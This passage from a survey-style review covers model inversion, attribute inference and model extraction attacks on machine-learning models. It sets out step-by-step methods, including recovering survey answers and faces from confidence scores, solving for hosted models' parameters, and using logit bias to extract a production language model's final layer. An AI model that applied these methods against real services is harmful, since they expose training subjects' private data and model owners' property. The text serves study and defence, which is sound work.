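| White-box | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the model helped the attacker very little. With 50, imputation did no better than picking patients at random, while a white-box attacker, who looks for the ten neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with the hidden attribute, was right half the time. Query access helped much less, and Jayaraman and Evans conclude that black-box attacks rarely reveal anything that imputation would not.

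They tested a later attack rather than the warfarin one. Its developers had reported that it beat the 2014 method, but in three of four tests it was less accurate than always guessing the most common value. The warfarin study fits their account in one respect, because its purpose-built classifier, in effect an imputation model trained on the full data, was more accurate than inversion. But the 2014 attacker had no complete patient records, only the frequency of each attribute, and using the dosing model was 22 points more accurate than using those frequencies alone.

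How much an attacker can learn from a model therefore depends on what is already public. Other researchers had already published the relationship between genes and warfarin doses, so a well-read attacker would have learned little from one more model. An attacker would learn more if a hospital released a model of a rare disease that nobody else had studied.

Two further experiments tested whether the leak came from individual records. Jayaraman and Evans identified, on average, 39 Hispanic patients whom the white-box attack exposed and imputation missed. After they deleted these patients from the training data and retrained the model, about 23 of them were still exposed, along with 11 patients who had not been exposed before. Training with differential privacy at ε = 1 reduced the hospital model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%, but the attack remained about as successful. In the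 same test on census data, the attack did slightly better against the private model.

Patients therefore cannot protect themselves from this kind of inference by withholding their data. The only remedies Jayaraman and Evans see are to restrict access to the model or find technical ways to limit what it discloses.

The result also shows a difference between the 2011 taxonomy's two definitions of a privacy violation. The definition about users' privacy covers the whole warfarin attack, but the one about confidential training information excludes guesses about validation patients' genotypes, even correct ones, because those patients were never in the training data.

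## Recovering survey answers and faces from confidence scores, 2015

The warfarin attack used a formula printed in medical journals. By 2015 several companies were offering access to trained models over the internet. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, by three of the warfarin researchers, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, examined what a customer of such a service could learn about the people in the training data. The researchers recovered answers to intimate survey questions from decision trees, and recognisable faces from face-recognition models. Both attacks relied on information the services returned about how confident a model was.

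### An attacker who is only a customer

The attacker in this threat model is a client who uses the interface as it was designed. The client does not break into the server or collude with the provider, never sees the training data, and cannot draw more records from the same population. The client can choose each query based on the answers to earlier ones.

The model's owner decides what else the client gets. BigML, which then had the largest marketplace of trained models, let owners publish a decision tree either as a black box, which other users could only query, often for a fee, or as a white box, which they could download whole. In both cases BigML published the frequency of each answer in the training data and a confusion matrix, which shows how often the model predicts each label for each true label. The downloaded tree also included the number of training records on each of its paths.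 White-box access was therefore an ordinary product option, whereas the attacker described by Ateniese and colleagues had to take a vendor's software apart to get it.

### Survey answers from decision trees

A decision tree classifies a record by testing its features one after another. It predicts the most common label among the training records that took the same path through the tree. The confidence score is the share of those records with that label.

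Fredrikson and colleagues attacked decision trees that BigML users had built from two surveys. The news site FiveThirtyEight had commissioned one survey to see whether people who take risks prefer their steak rare. Removing incomplete rows left 332 respondents, and the attacker tried to infer whether each had admitted to cheating on a partner. The other survey, the General Social Survey, is a long-running study of US residents and supplied 16,127 usable rows. There, the attacker tried to infer who had watched a pornographic film in the past year. In both cases the attacker knew most of the person's other answers. The researchers ran the trees on their own machine to avoid burdening BigML's servers.

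The black-box attack uses the 2014 algorithm but replaces the dosing model's error statistics with the confusion matrix. It needs only two to four queries per person. The white-box attack also uses the path counts. Suppose a respondent's known answers fit two paths that split at the question about cheating. Nine training records followed the "yes" path and one followed the "no" path. If the attacker knows the respondent was in the survey, "yes" is the better guess, even though only 17% of all respondents gave that answer.

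More generally, the attacker gives each possible answer v the score

score(v) = Pr[v] · (Σ pᵢ over paths that fit v and the known answers) / (Σ pⱼ over all paths that fit v)

where pᵢ is the share of training records on path i and Pr[v] is the answer's overall frequency. (The paper prints both sums with the same limits. They would then cancel, so the lower one presumably covers the whole tree.) If every path includes the question about cheating, the lower sum equals Pr[v], and the scores in the example are simply 9/332 and 1/332.

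The table gives the results for the published trees. Precision is the share of the attacker's "yes" guesses that were right, and recall is the share of the true "yes" answers that the attacker found. The last row is for a tree trained directly on the original data to predict the sensitive answer.

| | Steak: accuracy | Steak: precision | Steak: recall | General: accuracy | General: precision | General: recall |
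|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 86.4% | 100.0% | 21.1% | 80.3% | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| Black-box attack | 85.8% | 85.7% | 21.1% | 80.0% | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| Coin flip | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Always "No" | 82.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Purpose-built tree | 99.8% | 100.0% | 98.6% | 80.3% | 61.5% | 2.3% |

The percentages for the steak survey represent small numbers of people, since only about 57 respondents had admitted to cheating. The white-box attack correctly identified 12 of them with no false positives, while the black-box attack also found 12 but wrongly identified two others. In the General Social Survey, roughly 3,200 people had answered "yes". The white-box attack found about 22 of them with no false positives, and the black-box attack found about 32 but wrongly identified about 50 others. The black-box result is still better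 than chance. The 50% precision listed for a coin flip is a mistake, because random guesses would be right only as often as people answered "yes", which is about 17% of the time in one survey and 20% in the other.

On the General Social Survey, both attacks have lower reported accuracy than always answering "No", which is listed at 82.0%. The white-box figures contradict each other, because an attack whose "yes" answers are all correct must be at least as accurate as always answering "No". The other rows fit a "No" share of about 80.2%, so the 82.0% is probably an error or comes from a different set of rows. Against a baseline of 80.2%, the white-box attack is more accurate by about 0.1 percentage points, and the black-box attack is still slightly less accurate.

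Fredrikson and colleagues conclude that publishing either tree substantially increases the risk to respondents. The steak survey results support this for about a fifth of the people who answered "yes" to the sensitive question. In the General Social Survey, it is true of fewer than one in a hundred such people. However, the attack revealed the answers of those 22 or so people with certainty, which a blackmailer might find more useful than many doubtful guesses. The purpose-built tree did little better, finding only 2.3% of the "yes" answers, so the other answers in that survey were evidently poor predictors of the sensitive one.

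Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, argue that accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is much more common than the other. They recommend measures including the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect guesses and 0 for guesses no better than random. The white-box attack scores about 0.43 on the steak survey and 0.07 on the General Social Survey.

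Being in the training data also mattered more in the survey attacks than in the warfarin attack. To compare respondents inside and outside the training data, Fredrikson and colleagues trained 100 new trees on random halves of each dataset. Being in the training half raised the attacker's precision by as much as 70% and recall by as much as 20%. For warfarin, the gap was only about 3 points. A path through a tree that only a few respondents took works almost like a lookup table, so much of this leak came from individual records, the kind of leak that differential privacy limits.

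The researchers tried a simpler defence, controlling where in the tree the sensitive question appears. When they put the question about cheating at the top, the tree predicted steak preferences best, and the attack was only 1% more accurate than always answering "No". The attack also did badly when the question came very late, because many paths then never reached it. They tested this on one small survey and did not check whether the best position would be the same for other data.

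### Faces from a name

The 2014 method tries every possible value of the unknown attribute. This was impossible for the face photographs in this experiment, which had about 10,304 pixels, each with a brightness anywhere between 0 and 1. Fredrikson and colleagues instead started from a blank image and improved it step by step.

A face-recognition model returns a confidence score for every person it knows. The attacker, who has only the victim's name, looks for the image x that gets the highest score for that name, f_name(x). This is the same as minimising the cost c(x) = 1 − f_name(x). The gradient ∇c(x) shows, for each pixel, how the cost would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker changes all the pixels at once in the direction that lowers the cost,

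x_new = x − λ∇c(x)

with a step size λ of 0.1, and repeats this up to 5,000 times. The search ends early if the score is high enough or has stopped improving.

The researchers trained three models on a public set of 400 black-and-white photographs from AT&T Laboratories Cambridge, with ten photographs of each of 40 people. They used seven photographs of each person for training and three for testing. Softmax regression, the simplest model, has one weight per pixel for each name. The multilayer perceptron adds a hidden layer of 3,000 units between the pixels and the names. The stacked denoising autoencoder has two hidden layers that learn to compress images. To attack the autoencoder, the attacker searched among compressed images, removing noise and sharpening the picture after each step.

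| Model | Error on test photographs | Average time per face | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 7.5% | 1.4 seconds | 5.6 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 4.2% | 22 minutes | 3,096 |
| Stacked denoising autoencoder | 3.3% | 12 minutes | 4,729 |

To test whether the reconstructed faces resembled the victims, the researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers saw a reconstructed face and five photographs, and either chose the matching person or answered that none matched. The victim was among the five in 80% of the trials. The victim's photograph came from the test set, so workers had to recognise the person rather than a particular training image.

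With softmax regression, workers identified the victim more than 80% of the time on average when the victim was present, compared with about 17% for random guessing among the six answers. Including trials in which the victim was absent, they were right 75% of the time. Skilled workers, defined as those who had completed at least five tasks with at least 75% accuracy, came close to 95%. These were probably tasks in this study, in which case the researchers selected the group partly for doing well on the test. Results were weaker for the other two models. The perceptron produced faint outlines and the autoencoder blurred faces, though workers still did at least twice as well as chance. The more accurate models were harder to invert, but later attacks reversed this pattern.

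### Black-box access and rounded scores

The times in the table assume white-box access, which lets the attacker compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can estimate it by changing one pixel at a time and watching the score. That takes about two queries per pixel, or more than 20,000 for a single step. Against softmax regression, which needs few steps, Fredrikson and colleagues took about a minute to produce images that looked identical to the white-box ones. They calculated that recovering a single face from either of the other two models would take 50 to 80 days. An attacker who first copied the model could compute the gradients on the copy.

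The researchers ran these tests on their own computer and did not target any commercial face-recognition service. Against a hosted model, recovering one face would take over 100,000 queries with the softmax attack and more than 60 million with the perceptron attack. The paper's claim that an attacker needs only a name and access to the interface is therefore well supported for the simplest model but much less so for the others.

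Rounding the scores stopped the black-box attack. If brightening a pixel raises the score from 0.0312 to 0.0313, and the service rounds to the nearest 0.05, the attacker sees no change and learns nothing about that pixel. With scores rounded to the nearest 0.05, the attack produced no recognisable face, and with rounding to 0.1 it produced no image at all. Most users of a face-recognition service would hardly notice the rounding.

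But the researchers acknowledge that they tested rounding only against their existing attack. An attacker who knew about the rounding could change many pixels at once, or make larger changes, until the rounded score moved. For attribute inference, Mehnaz and colleagues later built an attack that uses only the predicted labels, so rounding the scores has no effect on it. It did about as well as their own attack with full scores, which did poorly in tests by Jayaraman and Evans.

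### One name for two attacks

After 2015, "model inversion" could mean inferring one person's hidden attribute or producing a typical image of a class. Mehnaz and colleagues call the first "model inversion attribute inference" and the second "typical instance reconstruction". *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) gives "model inversion" as another name for attribute inference, while most papers on images use it only for reconstruction.

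The difference affects what counts as success. In attribute inference, the attacker's guess about a particular person is either right or wrong. Image reconstruction succeeds if the image resembles the class, even if it matches no training image. Researchers assess the resemblance by asking people or using other models.

This leads to the main criticism of the face attack, which is that it recovers something like an average of a class and not anyone's record. For softmax regression, the mathematics shows why. Training by gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights w_k for person k in proportion to

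Σ (1[y = k] − f_k(x)) · x

where the sum runs over the training photographs x, y is the name of the person in the photograph, and 1[y = k] is 1 for photographs of person k and 0 for all others. Photographs of person k are therefore added and everyone else's are subtracted. If the weights start near zero, they end up as a blend of the victim's seven photographs minus a blend of the other people's. From a blank image, the first step of the attack adds roughly the victim's weights minus the average weights for all names. The attacker is looking at a picture of the weights.

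The experiment is convincing because an average of seven photographs of one person still looks like that person. If a hospital's model sorted chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "healthy", the same attack would at best produce a typical X-ray of pneumonia, from which no one could identify a patient. Reconstruction therefore violates privacy when each class is a person, as in face recognition, and it may do so when a class is a small group whose members share a secret.

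### Reconstruction with generative models

The 2015 method failed on larger networks. In *The Secret Revealer* (2019), Zhang, Jia and colleagues tried it on three deep networks that recognised 1,000 celebrities. It produced images of meaningless patterns, although the attacked networks assigned them to the right person. A separate classifier that the researchers trained to check the results recognised the victim in about 0% of the images.

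Zhang and colleagues solved this by restricting the search to images that look like faces. They trained a generative adversarial network on public photographs of other people. Such a network has a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D, which scores how real an image looks. The attacker then searches for the numbers z that minimise

−D(G(z)) − 100 · log C(G(z))

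where C is the target model's confidence that the image shows the victim. The first term favours realistic faces and the second favours the victim's face. The separate classifier recognised the victim in 28% to 46% of the results, depending on the network. A generator used without the target model scored 0%, so the identity did come from the target. The attack requires white-box access.

Networks that predicted better were also easier to invert. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this, showing that the more a model relies on a sensitive feature to predict the label, the closer an ideal attacker gets to that feature's true distribution. Wu and colleagues had found the same tension between accuracy and privacy in private models of warfarin doses.

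In a test on handwritten digits, differential privacy gave little protection, even at ε = 0.1. The researchers used digits because they could not train a useful face recogniser with differential privacy. An attack on a digit model recovers the typical shape of a 5 or an 8, which is not private information about anyone and which differential privacy is not meant to hide. The problem would be more serious in face recognition, because a guarantee that covers single photographs is much weaker for a person with seven of them in the training set.

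Later attacks use better generators, and some no longer need access to the model's internals. According to *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025), generative black-box attacks can produce better results than comparable white-box ones. Reported success rates for white-box attacks on faces have passed 90%.

### How often do the reconstructions look like the victim?

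Those rates come from the kind of test that Zhang and colleagues introduced, in which a second classifier trained on the same private photographs evaluates the images. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, showed that this classifier often accepts images that do not resemble the victim. They repeated the assessment for 27 combinations of attack, target and data, using Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model that can compare images. They gave it each reconstruction with four real photographs of the victim and used it to judge whether they showed the same person. On pairs of real photographs, it recognised the same person 94% of the time and wrongly matched different people 4% of the time.

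In one widely used test, the attack's success rate was 91% when judged by the standard classifier and 28% when judged by Gemini. No combination reached 80% when judged by Gemini. Ho and colleagues then compared the reconstructions Gemini had rejected in this test with photographs of strangers who had been assigned names at random. The standard classifier matched 89% of the rejected reconstructions to the victim's name, but matched under 1% of the strangers to their assigned names. The rejected reconstructions evidently contained patterns that both classifiers respond to but that mean nothing to a human viewer. *SoK* (2025), a review of reconstruction attacks, describes an extreme case in which images resemble random noise but the evaluating classifier still accepts them with high confidence.

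Other recent work supports the view that these attacks recover what a class has in common. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) gave each training photograph a random name, so that a network could learn the names only by memorising each photograph. The network memorised almost all of them, and the attack failed. They also trained a network on photographs with about 98% of the pixels deleted. The attack still succeeded on 59% of attempts by the standard test, compared with 63% for a network of similar accuracy trained on complete photographs. By contrast, the 2015 survey attack worked best on people whose individual records the tree had nearly memorised.

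Later defences have had the same weakness as rounding did in 2015. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested published defences by changing only the attacker's cost function and step size. On one set of faces, the attack's success rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against a defence called NegLS, and from 40.1% to 87.3% against Trap-MID. An undefended network also leaked more than earlier tests had shown, as the rate rose from 82.3% to 96.9%.

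These figures again come from the standard classifier, so they do not mean that 97% of the faces would be recognisable. Smith and colleagues rescored the same images from the original attack with a classifier that had gone through adversarial training, which trains a classifier to ignore tiny changes to an image and rely more on features that people can see. With this classifier, the rate for the undefended network fell from 82.3% to 46.3%, while the rate for a target network that had itself gone through adversarial training rose from 43.0% to 90.1%.

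Strengthening the attacks did not help against one network, where the success rate stayed at 5.8%. Torp and colleagues had deliberately trained it to recognise people by patterns invisible to humans, which leaves an attacker little to reconstruct. The training that protects the network from this privacy attack also makes it more vulnerable to an integrity attack, in which tiny changes to an image fool it.

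## Copying models hosted by Amazon and BigML, 2016

A company may keep a model secret because customers pay to use it, because its training data are sensitive, or because it detects spam or fraud and works less well once attackers understand it. If the company offers the model through a prediction service, anyone who pays the fee can still query it. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that, for several common kinds of model, a customer could use the answers to build a near-perfect copy, in some cases for a few cents. One of the five researchers, Thomas Ristenpart, had also worked on the warfarin and face attacks.

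Lowd and Meek had recovered the weights of linear filters in 2005, but only to evade the filters. In the 2016 paper, copying is a harm in itself because a model's owner loses income if a customer copies the model and stops paying. The platform can also lose money if it trains models cheaply and recovers the cost through prediction fees. A customer could upload a huge dataset, have the platform train a model on it, and copy the model after a few hundred queries.

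The researchers compared five services. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML returned a confidence score with every label, but PredictionIO did not. Google and BigML let model owners charge other users for predictions, and Google's minimum charge was $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

### Solving for the parameters

The simplest target is logistic regression, which all five services offered. The model multiplies each of its d features by a weight, adds up the results and a constant β, and converts the sum into a score p between 0 and 1:

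p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + β))

An attacker can undo the conversion by taking the log-odds of the score:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + β

The attacker chose the x values and has seen p, so each answer gives a linear equation in which only the d weights and β are unknown. Solving for these d + 1 unknowns takes d + 1 independent equations.

Suppose a hospital hosts a model that predicts whether a patient will miss an appointment. It has two features, the number of appointments the patient has missed before and the number of months since booking. An outsider sends three queries:

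| Missed before | Months since booking | Returned score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.119 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.378 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.269 | −1.0 |

The first row gives β = −2. The weights are 1.5 for each missed appointment and 1 for each month of waiting, since those are the amounts by which they raise the log-odds. The outsider can now predict the score of any patient without paying. Someone with two missed appointments and a one-month wait has log-odds of −2 + 3 + 1 = 2, and a score of 0.881. The queries have to be independent. If the third had been for a patient with two missed appointments and no wait, the outsider could have calculated the answer from the other two and would have learned nothing about the effect of waiting.

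Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and 113 at most, to copy models trained on six two-class datasets. The copies gave the same label as the original on every tested input, and their scores differed by less than a billionth. At Google's minimum price, the largest attack would have cost about six cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, not on the amount of training data.

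### More classes, hidden layers and trees

A model with c classes has a set of weights for each class, or c(d + 1) parameters in all, and returns c scores per query. The equations are no longer linear in the parameters, so the researchers fitted the copy numerically, adjusting its parameters until its scores matched the ones they had collected. This is much like ordinary training, except that the copy is trained on another model's scores. One target, a five-class softmax regression, had 530 parameters. The copy agreed with it on 99.96% of test inputs after 265 queries and on all of them after 530.

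The same method works on small neural networks, but less reliably, because the fitting can end with parameters that only roughly reproduce the original model's answers. For a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 parameters, the copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs after 2,225 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125.

Decision trees need another approach, because their scores change in jumps rather than smoothly. Every input that ends at the same leaf gets the same label and score, and the attacker can use this pair to recognise the leaf. Suppose a query for a 50-year-old patient returns "will attend, 0.83", and changing the age to 0 or to 100 returns other scores. The tree must split on age both below and above 50. By repeatedly halving the two intervals, the attacker finds that the answer changes at 40 and at 60. The attacker repeats this for every feature to find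 all the conditions for reaching that leaf, then queries inputs just outside those conditions to find new leaves.

This fails when several leaves share a label and score. A tree from the steak survey had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct pairs of label and score, and the copy agreed with it on 92% of test inputs. The researchers did better by using incomplete queries, which BigML also answered. If the attacker leaves every feature blank, the answer comes from the top of the tree. Filling in one feature at a time then shows which feature the tree tests first, and the attacker works down from there. With incomplete queries, the copy of the steak tree agreed with the original on every tested input. Across eight public trees, the method needed between 1,150 and 29,609 queries, and the copies agreed with the originals on at least 99.6% of inputs.

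### The tests on live services

Tramèr and colleagues trained the target models in their own accounts to avoid stealing anyone's property. They used the interfaces as any customer could and did not try to get around access controls. All the copies in the table agreed with the originals on 100% of tested inputs.

| Service | Model | Data | Queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Circles (artificial) | 278 | 28 seconds | $0.03 |
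| Amazon | Logistic regression | Iris flowers | 644 | 68 seconds | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds | $0.15 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 10.5 minutes | Set by owner |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 35 minutes | Set by owner |

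The circles model has only two features, so three queries would have been enough if Amazon had fed the features straight into the regression. But by default, Amazon sorted each numeric feature into bins that held equal numbers of training records, and gave each bin its own weight. The attacker first had to find the edges of the bins by searching for values at which the score changed, which took most of the queries. The edges also revealed how the customers' values were distributed in the training data.

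The models were small and trained on public data, and the attackers knew or could guess what kind of model each service used. Under these conditions, the copies were practically perfect, and copying a model cost so little that anyone who wanted a few thousand predictions would have saved money by copying it first.

### Hiding or rounding the scores

If a service returns only labels, an attacker can train a copy on labelled queries, query the inputs about which the copy is least certain, and train again. For linear models with two classes, this took 827 queries on average to reach 99% agreement. Lowd and Meek's method was more exact but needed about 2,050 queries, some 50 times as many as solving equations. For models with more than two classes, it took about 26,000 queries on average to exceed 99.9% agreement.

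With the scores hidden, neural networks were the hardest models to copy. After 108,200 queries on average, the copies agreed with the originals on 99.2% of test inputs. That many queries would cost about $11 at Amazon's price, and the researchers were unsure whether such an attack would save a customer any money. Hiding the scores therefore makes a model more expensive to copy, but whether that is enough to deter copying depends on the model's value.

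Rounding the scores was a weaker defense. BigML already rounded to five decimal places, and rounding to four made no difference to the equation-solving attack. Rounding to two weakened it, but it still did far better than attacks that used only labels. In the appointment example, an outsider who sees the rounded scores 0.12, 0.38 and 0.27 calculates weights of 1.50 and 1.00 and a constant of −1.99, which is nearly exact. Equation solving works with inputs that are far apart, so rounding affects it less than the 2015 face attack, which relied on tiny changes to single pixels. Most of the decision trees were more sensitive to rounding, which makes leaves harder to tell apart.

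Differential privacy does not address the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that ignores its training data and sets every weight to zero, which is perfectly private but produces a model that anyone can copy.

### How a copied model exposes people

Stealing a model can harm the people in its training data. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with the softmax face model from the 2015 study. They used 41,216 queries to copy the model, which has 412,160 weights, and then ran the white-box attack on the copy. The reconstructed faces looked the same as those from the original.

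By their count, reconstructing all 40 faces directly would take around 800,000 queries and 16 hours. Copying the model first took a twentieth of the queries and about 11 hours, including 10 hours of computation on the attacker's own machine. Reconstructing one face directly would take about 20,600 queries, half as many as copying the model, but that figure covers only one step of the search. At the 2015 average of 5.6 steps, copying the model first would take fewer queries even for one face.

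Some models can reveal training records without any inversion. Kernel logistic regression stores some of its training examples as parameters and compares each new input with them. The researchers built such a model with 20 stored images of handwritten digits, solved for its parameters, and obtained recognisable versions of the images. No hosted service offered this kind of model at the time, so this attack did not put anyone's data at risk.

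The same queries can expose the owner's secrets and violate the training subjects' privacy, so a taxonomy that treats these as separate categories has to allow for attacks that fall under both.

### What counts as a copy

Tramèr and colleagues measured how often the copy gave the same answer as the original. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls this fidelity and distinguishes it from accuracy, which is how often the copy is right. If a hosted model reads 90% of X-rays correctly, a copy with perfect fidelity repeats its mistakes and is also right 90% of the time. A model that read every X-ray correctly would be more accurate, but it would agree with the original on only 90% of them.

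A rival who copies a model to sell its predictions wants accuracy and has no use for the original's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues call this motive theft. They call the other motive reconnaissance, where the attacker is preparing to evade the original or to find out who was in its training set. That attacker wants fidelity, because both attacks depend on how the original behaves.

Fidelity is measured over a particular range of inputs, such as typical X-rays. Functional equivalence is stricter and requires the copy to give the same answer as the original on every possible input. The strictest aim is to recover the exact parameters, but for many neural networks no number of queries can achieve this. In a common type of network, for example, an owner can double all the weights leading into a unit and halve those leading out of it without changing any answer, so queries cannot show which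 version the owner has.

The aims also differ greatly in difficulty. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 95.75% accuracy. They had the network's 50,000 training images but not the labels. A copy made with 250 queries reached 88% accuracy, and one made with 4,000 reached 93.3%.

High fidelity was harder to achieve. In a test on pictures of clothing, the researchers gave the attacker the original's entire training set and training method, but the copies agreed with the original on only 93.4% of test images. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and models trained with different choices disagree on some inputs. Fixing those choices raised agreement only to 93.7%, because graphics processors still introduced small variations in the calculations.

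To do better, the researchers calculated the weights directly by finding the inputs at which individual units switch on or off. This gave functionally equivalent copies, but only of networks with one hidden layer and only if the service returned very precise scores. They also proved that making such a copy of some networks takes an exponential number of queries.

The term "model extraction" covers attacks with quite different aims. The copies of Amazon's logistic regressions met the strictest aim that could be tested, since they matched the original on every tested input. Later attacks on larger models have achieved only much weaker aims.

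### One layer of a production language model

Modern language models have far too many parameters to recover by solving equations, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could recover one layer exactly, apart from an ambiguity that queries cannot completely resolve.

A language model picks the next token, a word or part of a word, by giving every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Its last layer calculates the logits by multiplying an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W, which has one row for each token. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h, the model's width, is typically a few thousand, so the logits contain only h independent pieces of information. If h were 2, the logits for any third prompt would be a weighted sum of the logits for the first two. An attacker can find h by collecting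 logits for random prompts until each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones, then counting the independent lists. These lists also determine W, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

No provider returned full lists of logits. OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose, for instance to discourage a word. This was enough. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five beside the token R that the model would normally prefer. If y is a returned log-probability and z a logit without the bias, then for each boosted token i

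z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

(The paper prints the last sign as a minus.) Going through a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens four at a time takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models. They found that the older models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, for $1 and $2, and recovered their last layers for $4 and $12. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these two widths and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the last layers of these two models would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so.

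OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive, in ways similar to those the paper proposes. One proposal is to refuse any query that both sets a bias and asks for log-probabilities, because the combination makes the attack about ten times cheaper. As in 2016, hiding the scores does not fully prevent the attack. If customers can still set biases, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses it, and work out the logits from that.

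The attack did little practical damage. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond the last layer and no immediate use for the layer they had extracted. They left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation does.

### Distillation: attack, breach of contract or ordinary practice?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. An attacker does not need to recover any parameters, and the new model can have a different design. A language model's outputs also contain more information than a label. According to eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained*, Tramèr compares a model's written reasoning to a mathematics book that shows every step and not just the answers. Companies now guard this reasoning more closely than plain answers, much as the 2016 paper suggested that services might withhold confidence scores.

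In February 2026, the US developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that the companies had used proxies to get around regional restrictions and avoid detection. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, highlights the agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million, which they say leaves out the cost of distilled data.

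Some of the advisory's dates conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but also that R1 appeared in early 2025. The models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of this, but the dates as printed cannot be right. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) object that the agencies provided no evidence.

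China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *商务部新闻发言人就美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告答记者问*, calls distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and adds that US companies' own reports describe distilling Chinese models. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as standard practice in July talks with the US Commerce Department, according to a US official cited in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report from November. They were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

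There is a good technical case for calling this model extraction. The accuracy attacks of Jagielski and colleagues use distillation, in which the attacker trains a new network on the original's answers. The theoretical paper *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists distillation as a use of model stealing that need not be malicious. But the result is only loosely a copy. A developer that trains on Claude's answers wants a capable model and has no reason to reproduce Claude's mistakes. It usually wants particular skills, such as programming, and combines the answers with other data. Tramèr and colleagues required a close match with the original, so they would not have counted most such models as successful extractions.

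Sources also disagree about how much distillation contributes. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. The published examples that Reuters found are modest. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to produce 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model, whereas the US accusations involve millions of exchanges. The published examples show that the technique is common, but not how much the six companies relied on it.

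The case for breach of contract is simpler. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's terms require permission for this. A customer who agrees to such terms and trains a rival model anyway has broken the agreement, however common the technique is. The Ministry of Commerce replies that some US companies abuse their market position to impose unfair terms, such as broad regional restrictions. The ministry is disputing whether the terms are legitimate, which does not show that anyone complied with them.

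Distilling a model in breach of contract is not necessarily theft. Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, argues that US copyright does not cover most model outputs and that trade-secret law generally permits reverse engineering. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) therefore treats the legal question as depending on how the developer gained access. If the accusation about fraudulent accounts is true, those accounts matter more in court than the training itself. The accusation may be hard to prove because the owner must show who was behind queries spread over many accounts and proxies, as Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out.

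The view that distillation is ordinary practice also has support on the American side. Anthropic and the three agencies all describe it as legitimate in general, and developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, which weakens any claim that only Chinese companies do it. But a developer that distils its own model needs nobody else's permission, so that practice does not settle whether Chinese companies may distil other developers' models without permission.

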